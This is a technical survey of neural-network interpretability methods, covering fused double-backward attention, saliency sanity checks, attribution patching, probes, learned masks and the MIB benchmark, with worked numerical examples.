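Attention produces a table with one weight for each pair of tokens. At 8,192 tokens, one table has 67 million entries. With 12 attention heads and four texts in a batch, one set of tables takes up about 13 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Differentiating twice requires several sets.

Fused attention programs, such as FlashAttention, avoid storing these tables. They compute one small tile at a time in the GPU's fast on-chip memory, then discard it. For the backward pass, they recompute each tile from a few saved numbers per token. Programmers write this backward pass by hand as a single operation, so PyTorch can run it but has no rule for differentiating it. Gradient readouts that need only first derivatives can therefore use fused attention. Training grad decoding and the two-round method for Jacobian-vector products can't, because both differentiate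 the backward pass. Rohweder and colleagues switched to slower, unfused attention for this reason.

Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *FlashBoB*, wrote a fused program for the missing step. ("BoB" stands for backward-over-backward, another name for double backward.) The difficulty is that later results for a token depend on totals over its whole row of the table, which seems to require going through the row several times. But these totals enter the later formulas only as multipliers. For a total α, for instance,

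sum of P × (x − α × y) = (sum of P × x) − α × (sum of P × y)

The program can compute α and both sums on the right in one sweep, then combine them at the end. This reduces four sweeps to two, one along the rows and one along the columns. Between sweeps, the program saves its finished results and only two extra numbers per token and head. The answer is exact apart from rounding.

Givans and colleagues first tested a single attention layer with the dimensions of GPT-2 Small on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Standard PyTorch ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens, while FlashBoB reached 262,144. At 4,096 tokens, FlashBoB was about ten times as fast and used 28 times less memory. Its running time still grows quadratically with the number of tokens, however. Doubling the length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens raised the time for this one layer from 1.4 to 5.8 seconds.

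Whole models benefit less, because the rest of the network also needs memory and time. On ten language models, FlashBoB ran complete second-order steps, which compute how the gradient changes as the weights change, 1.6 to 3.8 times faster than the fastest exact alternative that fitted in memory. It also handled texts two to eight times as long. At 32,768 tokens, a full step on GPT-2 Small used about 125 gibibytes, compared with under 7 for the isolated attention layer. This GPU therefore could not train a whole model on texts of 262,144 tokens.

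None of these tests involved a gradient readout, but training one on long documents requires the same operation. For the 30-word sentences in the random grammars, an attention table has only 900 entries, so grad decoding doesn't need FlashBoB yet.

### Passes needed by each method

The table below counts passes for a 20-token sentence in a model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024. Activation patching needs a forward pass for each of the 480 hidden states, plus one for each of the two original texts. Each rerun can start at the layer where the replacement happens, which saves about half the arithmetic. Arora and colleagues point out that testing every subset of n components takes 2ⁿ forward passes, or about a million for 20 components.

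Mask learning trains a set of switches to find the parts of a network that matter for a task. This training takes a lot of computation, but it doesn't have to be repeated for every text. Arora and colleagues used 5,000 training steps in their extended benchmark. Two older mask-learning methods needed about 50 times as much computation as theirs to produce results for many mask sizes, because each size needed its own training run.

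| Method | Cost before the first readout | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct decoding | training the model for the task | 1 forward |
| Probe | 1 forward per labelled example, then training a small classifier | 1 forward |
| One gradient, trained model | none | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | none | 20 forward, 20 backward |
| Activation patching, every hidden state | none | 482 forward |
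| Jacobian lens, 1,000 texts | 1,000 forward, 1,024,000 backward | 1 forward, plus two matrix products per state read |
| Mask learning, one mask for a task | 5,000 training steps, each with at least 1 forward and 1 backward | none, as the mask applies to the whole task |

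## Testing whether a gradient readout reflects the model

A readout can highlight what a person would highlight without reflecting the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps from several gradient methods with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image and uses no trained model. The edge detector's output looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps and could coincide with the parts of the image that seemed relevant to the label, so a method that ignores the network could agree well with outlines drawn by people. Low agreement is also weak evidence that a readout fails to reflect the model, because the network may rely on something that people ignore.

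Labels become informative when the task is designed so that only one thing can determine the answer. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. The correct heatmap for a given picture therefore differs between the two models, and the gradient methods tested highlighted the object that determined the label. Ordinary training data rarely provides this kind of control, so most checks compare the readout with the model itself.

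### Randomise the weights

The easiest check is to destroy what the model has learned and see whether the readout changes. Adebayo and colleagues replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, and recomputed the heatmap at each stage. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95 per cent of the training set. If the heatmap stays the same after either change, it can't explain what the network learned from the data.

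Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero during the backward pass, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed even when all the network's weights were randomized.

With gradient × input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had become random, because these methods multiply by the input. Suppose the input is (10, 1), the trained gradient is (2, −3) and a random gradient is (−1, 2). The products are (20, −3) and (−10, 2). The first entry has the larger magnitude both times because the input is large there, but its sign flips. Adebayo and colleagues likewise found that the rankings of the heatmaps' absolute values stayed similar, while the correlation between signed rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Comparisons should therefore keep the signs. Gradient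 × activation probably has the same problem in transformers, where a few entries of the hidden states are far larger than the rest.

The choice of similarity measure can also determine whether a readout passes the test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that after full randomisation, a vision transformer's built-in heatmap kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original, which would suggest a clear failure, but the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, it is above 0.99 for (1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1), although they rank their entries in opposite orders. If a readout returns a short list of words, the overlap between the lists before and after randomisation is more relevant.

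One random network is not enough to show how much similarity to expect by chance. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) randomised a model with five seeds and compared the random models with one another as well as with the trained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a formal test that computes the same statistic, such as a probe's accuracy, for the trained model and for B randomised copies. If the trained model scores higher than every copy, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05. Accuracy above chance is a weaker result, because even a probe on a BERT model with random weights achieved it when predicting the sentiment of film reviews.

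Passing the randomisation test is only weak evidence that a readout is faithful. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that pure noise gets nearly the best possible score, because two independent noise maps don't resemble each other. Gradients in deep networks are also noisy, which helps them pass.

A faithful readout may also stay similar when layers are randomised. If the lower layers discard part of a picture, no upper layers can use it, so a good heatmap should leave that part blank before and after the upper layers are randomised. In networks whose layers add to a running total, as a transformer's do, randomising one layer may also barely change the output. Binder and colleagues saw this in the image classifier ResNet-34, whose logits before and after randomisation were clearly correlated. For a transformer, it is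 therefore safer to randomise every layer above the hidden state and confirm that the model's answers have changed.

Binder and colleagues also covered up parts of the picture and measured the effect on the output. In this test, guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat plain gradients, even though they had done badly under randomisation. The randomisation test can detect a readout that ignores the model, but it is a poor way to rank the readouts that pass.

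### Remove or replace the top-ranked states

The next check is to replace the hidden states that the readout ranks highest and measure how far the score falls. The readout fails if replacing the same number of randomly chosen states lowers the score just as much. Hou and Castanon ran tests of this kind by hiding and revealing words.

A replacement can lower the score just because it is unfamiliar to the network. Grey squares in a picture, or a hidden state of all zeros, may lead to a poor answer regardless of what they replaced. Binder and colleagues reduced this problem by using patches from a blurred copy of the picture. For hidden states, the usual solution is to take the replacement from a run on a second, similar text.

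Another solution is to remove the highlighted pixels from all the training images and train a new classifier, as *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) did. Because the new classifier was trained on images with these gaps, a fall in accuracy means the missing pixels held information about the label. But the new classifier is a different model, and the original may have relied on other clues.

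One can also keep the k highest-ranked components and replace everything else. The benchmark that Arora and colleagues used measures the result as

faithfulness = (score with top k kept − score with none kept) / (score with all kept − score with none kept)

If the logit difference is 4 in the full model, −1 with every component replaced, and 3 with ten components kept, faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8. The benchmark then computes the area under the curve of faithfulness against the fraction of components kept, from near zero to 1.

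Arora and colleagues point out that a random order gives an area of about 0.25, because faithfulness has to rise from about 0 to 1 by the time everything is kept. The area also has no upper limit, since a partial network can favour the answer more strongly than the full one. Their own method averages 5.6 on the benchmark's hidden test set, whereas subsets that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. The method therefore finds components that push hard towards the answer, but the partial networks are poor copies of the full one. For this reason, Arora and colleagues added a measure that counts how often the original answer stays ahead of the alternative and gives small subsets more weight.

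### Compare the estimates with real interventions

The direct way to check attribution patching is to make the replacements whose effects it estimates. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with the component that has the highest estimate and working down. This soon exposes components with a large estimate and little real effect, but those with a small estimate and a large effect are harder to find because they are low on the list. Kramár and colleagues traced such misses to two causes in language models with 410 million to 12 billion weights.

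Saturated attention can make the gradient underestimate the effect of a replacement. If only one key changes, its attention weight is an S-shaped function of its attention score. At a score of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is about 0.0025. If the replacement lowers the score to −2, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.02, but it actually falls by 0.88. Recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network corrects this error. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two forward passes.

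The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the score and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11 per cent, giving −9.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a hundred times too small. The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer with the gradient through that layer's contribution set to zero, then averages the sizes of the estimates. In a 24-layer model where one layer carries the whole indirect effect, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, and the average rises to about 0.44, which is still too low but makes the component much more likely to be checked.

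For one pair of prompts about cities and countries, most of the improvement for attention components came from recomputing attention, while GradDrop recovered the neurons that attribution patching had missed most badly. Cancellation tends to depend on the exact prompt, so GradDrop helps less when averaging over many prompts.

AtP\*, the method with both corrections, can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also replace random subsets of the components they haven't checked. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. They then use a statistical test to put an upper limit on the largest effect they could have missed.

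They tested only the ranking of components, so the estimated sizes need a separate check. They also recommend ordinary activation patching for whole layers. For a short sentence, a researcher can replace each hidden state in turn and check the entire readout.

### Repeat with other seeds, texts and settings

A readout that passes these checks once may still depend on arbitrary choices. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examined a method that uses integrated gradients to find a circuit, the set of connections a model uses for a task. Here the task was to complete a range of years with a later year. When the method combined results across texts differently and used different replacements, the circuit it found had an overlap of 0.086 with a typical circuit. Overlap is the number of shared connections divided by the number in either circuit, so at 0.086, two circuits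 of 100 connections each would share about 16.

Some of this variation can be real. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that the same method produces different circuits when researchers draw new texts from the same source, which suggests noise. But the paper also finds that different sentence templates activate different circuits in the model. It is therefore better to analyse each template separately and measure the variation within it.

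A test that makes small input changes, such as swapping one name for another, should also remeasure the effects of real replacements. If those effects stay the same while the readout changes, the readout is unstable. LeGrad's heatmaps moved to other parts of an object after a slight rotation, which is a warning sign of such instability.

Retraining the model with a new seed is a different test, because it produces a different model. If two words carry nearly the same information, one trained model may rely mainly on the first and another on the second. A readout that never reports ties must then rank the words differently for the two models or be wrong about one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general version of this conflict. Reporting the two words as tied avoids it.

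### Controls for a trained readout

With grad decoding, the parse could come from the gradients or from the classifier that turns them into labels. Khalighinejad and colleagues compared gradients with hidden states as the classifier's input, but they trained a separate transformer for each. They did not report results for an untrained score or shuffled trees, so the full set of controls below is a proposed test.

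Train grad decoding as usual, then freeze the transformer. For each row, train a new classifier of the same size for the same number of steps, with several seeds:

| Input to the new classifier | What a high F1 score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Gradients of the trained score | the reference result |
| Hidden states, from the last layer and averaged over layers | the states already hold the parse in a usable form |
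| Gradients of a score network with random weights | training the score added little |
| Gradients with both the score network and the transformer random | the classifier can work out the parse from traces of the words |
| Gradients of the trained score, with training trees shuffled among sentences of equal length | sentence length and common tree shapes account for the result |
| The first and last words of each span | the words alone account for the result |

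The shuffled trees won't bring the score down to zero, because every tree for a three-word sentence contains the whole sentence as a span. A classifier can learn to find that span without any information about the words. If the reference scored 82 and a random score network scored 80, training the score network would account for about two of the 82 points.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) ran similar controls for probes on five language models. It shuffled the labels, compressed the hidden states to 64 numbers with a random projection, and trained a classifier on word frequencies alone. Related control tasks for probes predate this paper, and the same reasoning applies to gradients.

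### A theorem about what contributions can reveal

Weakening a word may not lower the score, even if the word's attributed contribution is +1. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for an important class of methods, predicting this effect from the attribution can be no better than guessing.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns to the inputs add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one input each, it assigns each input the same contribution as it would for that input's function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs, have both properties.

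Take three models with a single input x, a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. With only one input, completeness fixes its contribution as the output at 2 minus the output at 0:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Contribution | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B: 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C: 3 − x | 3 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

A and B have the same contribution, but lowering x slightly reduces A's output and raises B's. B and C behave identically for x ≥ 1, yet their contributions have opposite signs. If someone who sees a contribution of 1 answers "rising" with probability q, they are right about A with probability q and about B with probability 1 − q. These success rates add up to 1, as they would for someone who ignored the contribution.

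The general result applies to any input, any one of its features and any two behaviours that the model might show as that feature varies within a chosen range. It has two main conditions. The class of models must be flexible enough to combine either behaviour with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks are. The baseline must also put some weight outside the range. Then any rule that uses only the contribution to tell the two behaviours apart satisfies

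true-positive rate + true-negative rate ≤ 1

Each rate is the worst case over all models that show the behaviour in question, so the theorem doesn't imply that integrated gradients is wrong half the time on the networks people train.

Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments suggest that the problem occurs in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether a feature's contribution revealed which direction of change would raise the output, and whether it revealed if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were almost always close to guessing. Plain gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. Those tests changed one pixel at a time and included no transformers, so they are only indirect evidence about hidden states.

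The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient because the plain gradient is not complete. It separates A from B in the table, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it is reliable for small enough changes. It can fail for larger ones. B's slope predicts that lowering x from 2 to 0.4 would raise the output by 1.6, but the output falls from 1 to 0.8. Gradient × activation isn't complete in general either, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but that doesn't make it reliable.

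A more dependable approach is to define the question and measure the answer. To find out whether a feature matters within some range, one can try random values in that range and see whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for the chance of detecting an effect, assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change. If that limit is one unit of output per unit of input, five tries will detect a change of 0.01 within a range of 0.05 about 92 per cent of the time. If ten features have to change together, reaching a similar success rate takes roughly 20,000 tries.

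Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest looking for a method that optimises the task directly, and Arora and colleagues present Matryoshka Attribution as one. It learns an order of components by repeatedly replacing those outside the top k and adjusting the order to preserve the model's answer. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the order unchanged, so the scores don't have to add up to anything and completeness doesn't apply. The more important difference is that the user chooses the loss it minimises.

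The method is still closely related to gradients. Arora and colleagues prove that its expected scores after a single step of plain gradient descent are a form of integrated gradients. Any advantage must come from the later steps, which measure the effect of replacing many components together and correct the order. Even then, the order applies only to the question used in training. For example, an order that shows which components suffice to keep "Mary" as the answer doesn't necessarily show whether slightly strengthening one of them would make "Mary" more likely.

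## Choosing between gradients, probes, interventions and learned masks

Several methods can give different results on the same hidden state and all be right. Suppose a state has three entries, h₁ = h₂ = h₃ = 1, and the score is min(h₁ + h₂, 1). Either of the first two entries is enough to keep the score at 1, and the score doesn't depend on the third.

| Method | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
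| Probe | Can a classifier read this entry from the state? | yes for all three, if they vary between texts |
| Gradient | Does the score respond to a small change? | no for all three |
| Intervention | Does the score change if a zero replaces the entry? | no for each entry alone, but yes for h₁ and h₂ together |
| Learned mask | What is the smallest set that keeps the score at 1? | h₁ alone, or h₂ alone |

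The probe detects an entry that the score never uses, while the gradient misses two entries that the score depends on. The mask removes a working backup. Each result is correct for the question its method addresses, but would mislead someone with a different question.

### Finding a tree and testing whether the model uses it

Research on syntax has dealt with these questions one after another. The structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, tests whether hidden states contain a whole tree of word-to-word links. It learns a matrix B and measures the distance between words i and j as

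distance(i, j) = length of (B × hᵢ − B × hⱼ)

Training adjusts B until the distances match the number of links between the words in the correct tree. In "bread with jam", "with" is one link from each of the other words, and "bread" and "jam" are two links apart. If the three hidden states are (0, 7), (1, −3) and (2, 5), a B that keeps the first entry and drops the second gives matching distances of 1, 1 and 2. A minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest total distance, then recovers the links.

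In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) used this probe to find where in BERT the parts of a tree become readable. They trained it on 40,000 simple sentences from Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser. Accuracy levelled off around the middle layers. Links inside small phrases, such as the subject, appeared at lower layers than links between the main verb and its dependents.

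They also looked at sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", where a singular noun comes between a plural subject and its verb. They report that the layer at which the links around the verb appear affects whether BERT prefers the correct verb form. But BERT-base got only 16 of 1,000 such sentences wrong, and a difference in layer doesn't prove that the model used the tree to choose the verb form.

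A probe with enough capacity can also learn the task from its training labels, whatever the hidden states contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks to measure this. For part-of-speech labels, a control task gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "bread" might always be labelled 17. The model didn't learn these random labels in training, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them word by word. If two probes identify parts of speech with 97 per cent accuracy, but one reaches 70 per cent on the control task and the other 92, the first is better evidence about what the hidden states contain. For links between words, a control task can instead give each word a random rule, such as always attaching to the first word of the sentence.

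A probe that passes this test still doesn't show that the model uses what it found. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the information and measures what happens to the model's predictions. If the probe reads a property along a direction v of length 1, the edited state is

h′ = h − (h · v) × v

Removing the direction v = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) gives (0, 4). The researchers then train a new linear probe on the edited states, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model's word predictions depended on the property. A weakness of removal is that it also deletes anything else that lies along the same directions.

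A direct comparison with gradients would recover the same trees twice from a single frozen model, using one classifier on the hidden states and another on the gradients. None of the studies discussed so far does this. The closest are those by Khalighinejad and colleagues, who trained a separate transformer for each kind of input, and by Tiwari and colleagues, who measured the overlap between features rather than which method recovered more. It is therefore still unclear which method recovers grammar better from a trained model.

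### Combining a probe with a gradient

A gradient can test whether a score responds to what a probe found, without rerunning the model. Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2018, start with a probe that separates one set of pictures, such as striped ones, from random pictures. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction v for "striped". The derivative of the "zebra" score along this direction is

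∇S(h) · v

If the gradient is (1, 2) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the derivative along v is 2.2. If v is about (0.89, −0.45), the derivative is zero, so the score doesn't respond to stripes even if the probe detects them well.

The full method, TCAV, reports the fraction of zebra pictures for which the derivative is positive. It uses only the sign, so a tiny positive derivative counts as much as a large one. To see what fraction chance would produce, the researchers repeat the procedure with directions learned from sets of random pictures.

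The same derivative gives a first-order estimate of the effect of amnesic probing. Removing v from the state should lower the score by about (h · v) × (∇S · v). In the earlier example, with h = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and a gradient of (1, 2), the estimated drop is 3 × 1 = 3.

One can also differentiate the probe's own output, as O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) did in *A Single Direction of Truth* to study hallucinations, here meaning statements that a source text doesn't support. They gave a language model a source followed by a continuation, and trained a linear probe on its hidden state at the final full stop. The probe reached an F1 of 0.99 on news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail. On invented stories that end in a contradiction, such as a bald character going for a haircut, it reached 0.75, compared with 0.66 for a word-overlap detector.

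The probe's output is a single number before it is converted to a probability, so it can serve as the score for a backward pass. O'Neill and colleagues took the dot product of the gradient at a hidden state and the vector that each attention head or feed-forward step adds to that state. Suppose the gradient is (2, −1). A step that adds (0.5, −3) contributes 1 + 3 = 4 to the probe's score, and one that adds (1, 2) contributes nothing. Making the first step's output 10 per cent larger should raise the score by about 0.4.

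O'Neill and colleagues averaged these contributions over the last sentence of the 100 texts with the highest probe scores in each dataset, and traced the signal to a few feed-forward steps in late layers. These texts are the clearest cases, so borderline ones may work differently. The contributions also explain the probe's score, not the model's output, so they ran a separate intervention. Adding or removing the probe's direction while a model generated text changed how often it made unsupported statements.

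TCAV uses a probe to trace a concept forwards to the model's answer, while O'Neill and colleagues use one to trace the concept back to the parts of the network that produced it.

### Tracing contributions in a forward pass

Another way to trace a concept or an answer to its sources is to label each contribution at the start and carry it through the network. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, split every hidden state into a sum of parts, one for each input token. At the start, each token's state consists entirely of its own part. The method then sends the parts through the layers separately:

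- Attention mixes the parts using the weights from the original run.
- Layer normalisation divides every part by the number it used in the original run.
- In the feed-forward step, each neuron keeps its original output, and the method divides that output among the parts with a softmax over how strongly each part drives the neuron.

At every layer, the parts add up exactly to the original hidden state. Multiplying the final parts by the output weights for a word gives each token's contribution to that word's logit, without a backward pass.

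The exact sum doesn't show that the shares are right, because any way of dividing up a neuron's output would preserve the total. The softmax rule gives some of a neuron's output even to parts that don't drive it. If one part drives the neuron with a strength of 1 and another with 0, the second gets 27 per cent. Fixing the attention weights, as RelP also does, leaves out whatever determined where the model attended. Memory is also a problem, since a 1,000-token text has a million parts per layer instead of 1,000 hidden states.

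Hong and colleagues tested DePass on factual questions and on sentences with two names. On a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the probability of the correct answer more than masking those chosen by gradient × input or integrated gradients. When they kept only the top tokens, all the methods did about equally well. They did not compare DePass with the repaired backward passes of AttnLRP or RelP, which would be stronger baselines.

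Another DePass experiment shows the difference between where information is stored and where it came from. Models received a question together with a false statement, and a truthfulness probe was used to choose which 30 per cent of misleading tokens to mask. An earlier method, TACS, masks tokens whose own hidden states the probe classifies as untruthful. DePass masks the tokens that contributed most to the probe's "untruthful" reading, wherever that reading occurred.

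On one set of factual prompts, Llama 2 7B answered correctly 57.5 per cent of the time without the false statement and 10.2 per cent with it. Masking with TACS raised the lower figure to 25.7 per cent, and masking with DePass raised it to 43.1 per cent. DePass did better than TACS on all six models with these prompts, but worse on both Qwen2 models in a multiple-choice test.

### Learning which parts are enough

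A learned mask accounts for the effect of replacing many parts together. The method gives each part a switch between 0 and 1, replaces the parts whose switches are off, and uses gradient descent to find switch values that preserve the answer. Many versions also add a penalty for each part kept.

The smallest input that preserves a model's answer can leave out information the model used. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, trained a small network to decide whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. For the list 8, 8, 3, 1, 3, 9, a search for the smallest sufficient input keeps a single 8, because that digit alone gives the same answer. But the network was right on more than 99 per cent of new lists, so it must have counted both the 8s and the 1s. They call this problem hindsight bias.

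Their remedy, DiffMask, combines a mask with a probe. A small classifier reads the hidden states up to some layer and predicts which inputs to mask, so it can drop a token only if those states already show that the token is unnecessary. At the starting vectors, before the network has combined the digits with the question, DiffMask kept all six digits. One layer later, it kept only the 8s and the 1s. In a 24-layer BERT answering questions about a passage, the classifier could discard an irrelevant hotel name only after 13 to 16 layers.

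On the digit task, the researchers knew from the network's hidden states which digits it kept for counting, and they defined the correct attribution as equal importance for each of those digits. DiffMask's average divergence from this attribution was 0.01, compared with 1.32 for integrated gradients. Part of this gap may come from the definition, because integrated gradients measures how much each digit contributes to the network's answer, which need not be equal for every digit the network counted.

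Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, learns an order instead of a single mask. At each step, it draws a random number k of components to keep and gives each component a switch

α = sigmoid(s + c)

where s is the component's learned score and c is a constant that makes the switches add up to k. Each component then takes the value α × (its own value) + (1 − α) × (its value from a second text). Varying k trains the order for small and large subsets together, so it needs no sparsity penalty.

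The gradient of the first training step is a centred form of gradient × activation, with a difference from a second text in place of the activation. For example, if four components have scores of zero and k = 2, every switch is at 0.5. The calculation multiplies each component's gradient at this half-replaced state by the difference between the component's own value and its replacement. If the results are 3, 1, 1 and −1, subtracting their average of 1 gives 2, 0, 0 and −2. Multiplying by the sigmoid's slope of 0.25 then gives updates proportional to 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Later steps repeat the calculation with the better components mostly switched on.

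The learned order also does better when the parts are weights. In a second version of the experiment on refusals, Arora and colleagues used a form of integrated gradients, with one random point on the path for each example, to choose which 1 per cent of weights to restore. This largely removed refusals, as the learned order had, but the model's score on a test of following instructions fell from 74.7 to 47.5, whereas with the learned order it fell to 71.7.

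### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers used to test each new method on tasks of their own choosing. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore built a common benchmark with four kinds of task:

- choosing between two names, as in the sentence about John and Mary
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- answering multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the text, such as the colour of a box
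- answering multiple-choice science questions from school exams

The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. There are 12 combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction separately and excluding models that can't do the task. Each text has a fixed second text that supplies the replacement values.

One part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find the components behind a task. Its main measure is the area under the faithfulness curve, which is about 1 for a perfect copy of the full model. A second, the distance measure, is the area between that curve and 1. It is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 if the subset at every size doubles the full model's preference for the correct answer.

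Arora and colleagues tuned and reran many of the methods. These are averages over the 12 combinations on the validation texts, for whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Compactness is their own measure, which gives more weight to small subsets:

| Method | Main measure | Compactness | Backward passes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation difference | 0.46 | 0.15 | 100–1,000 |
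| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 | 100–1,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 | 500–5,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1,000–10,000 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 | 100–1,000 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 | 100–1,000 |
| DBM, an older learned mask | 1.48 | 0.31 | 3,000 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 | 500 |

The plain gradient method scores not far above a random order, which scores 0.25. Integrated gradients needs more than 5 steps. Going from 5 to 10 raised its average score by more than half, but using 30 added nothing further. AttnLRP and GIM do about as well as integrated gradients with a tenth of the backward passes.

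RelP's low score comes only partly from holding the attention weights constant. When Arora and colleagues let the gradient flow through those weights, the score rose only to 0.85. AttnLRP also halves the gradient at the products inside attention, which seems to explain most of the remaining difference. Edin and colleagues, who developed GIM, acknowledge that no full theory explains why each of their repairs helps.

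Matryoshka attribution leads clearly on the main measure but is almost level with integrated gradients on compactness. A version with learning switched off scored 1.33 on the main measure, about the same as integrated gradients, so the lead comes from the later training steps. It also took fewer backward passes than integrated gradients with 10 steps, because it needs only one per step.

Matryoshka attribution's lead is larger when methods rank the connections between components instead of the components themselves. On the benchmark's hidden test set, its area score was 5.6, and the runner-up's was 1.95. But an area of 5.6 implies a distance score of at least 4.6, far worse than the score of about 0.7 for a random order. Arora and colleagues trained their method to maximise the preference for the correct answer, so the result fits their goal. A loss that penalises any departure from the full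 model would better suit someone who wants a faithful copy.

Estimated effects can be better than measured ones for choosing a set of components. Mueller and colleagues replaced connections one at a time and ranked them by the measured effect. On the two-name task, this method's distance score was 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for Qwen 2.5, where integrated gradients scored 0.01 to 0.02. They suggest that the method did poorly because it was slow and had to use fewer examples, and because the effect of replacing one connection can be a poor guide to the effect of replacing many together. In the example at the start of this section, replacing h₁ or h₂ alone changes nothing, so a ranking of single effects would put both level with the useless h₃.

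Combining methods can help. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the benchmark. One team averaged three gradient-based rankings with a learned mask that started from gradient scores. On the two-name task with GPT-2, this combination scored 2.43 on the main measure, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients alone. Another team resampled the training texts and dropped connections whose estimated effect kept changing sign. The competition didn't compare how much compute the methods used.

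The other part of the benchmark tests whether certain directions in a hidden state carry a given concept, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25 = 42. The sum 30 + 47 has no carry, so if a method has found the right directions, copying their values from a run on that sum into the run on 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32. Searching for directions with labelled examples produced the expected answer 65 per cent of the time at Llama's best layer, compared with 45 per cent for copying the whole hidden state. Sparse autoencoders, which learn directions without labels, did no better than the individual entries of the hidden state.

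This search trains a map to make interventions succeed, so it can go wrong in the same way as a powerful probe. In the competition, a more flexible, non-linear map raised the average success rate for changing a city's country in Llama from 58 to 70 per cent. But Arad and colleagues warn that such maps may find variables that the model doesn't contain, and call for further controls. A successful intervention is therefore stronger evidence if the researcher fixed the direction beforehand than if the direction was trained to make the intervention succeed.

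### A guide to choosing

Someone with thousands of correct parse trees who wants to parse new sentences should start with direct decoding. Grad decoding is worth trying mainly for a transformer trained from scratch with shared layers. If the model is frozen and labels are available, a linear probe is the easiest method to start with, and later tests can use the direction it learns to check whether the model uses the property.

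Without labels, the choice depends on how many texts need explaining. For a single decision, one backward pass with AttnLRP's or GIM's repairs gives a ranking. Integrated gradients with at least 10 steps is the alternative when the architecture has no ready-made rules. If the text is short and the model small, replacing each hidden state in turn measures the effects directly instead of estimating them. For a task with hundreds of paired texts, a learned order takes no more compute than integrated gradients and can optimise the measure of interest.

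| Purpose | What it requires | Start with | Then check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict trees for new sentences | many correct trees and a training run | direct decoding | F1 on unseen sentences |
| Find out whether states contain a property | labelled examples | linear probe | a control task |
| Find out whether the model uses it | the probe's direction and some reruns | removing or swapping the direction | random directions |
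| Test whether a decision responds to a concept | examples of the concept and one backward pass per text | TCAV | directions from random examples |
| Trace a concept to its source | a probe and one backward pass per text | gradient of the probe's score, or DePass | replacing the sources |
| Rank the words behind one decision | one backward pass, ideally with a second text | AttnLRP or GIM | replacing the top-ranked states |
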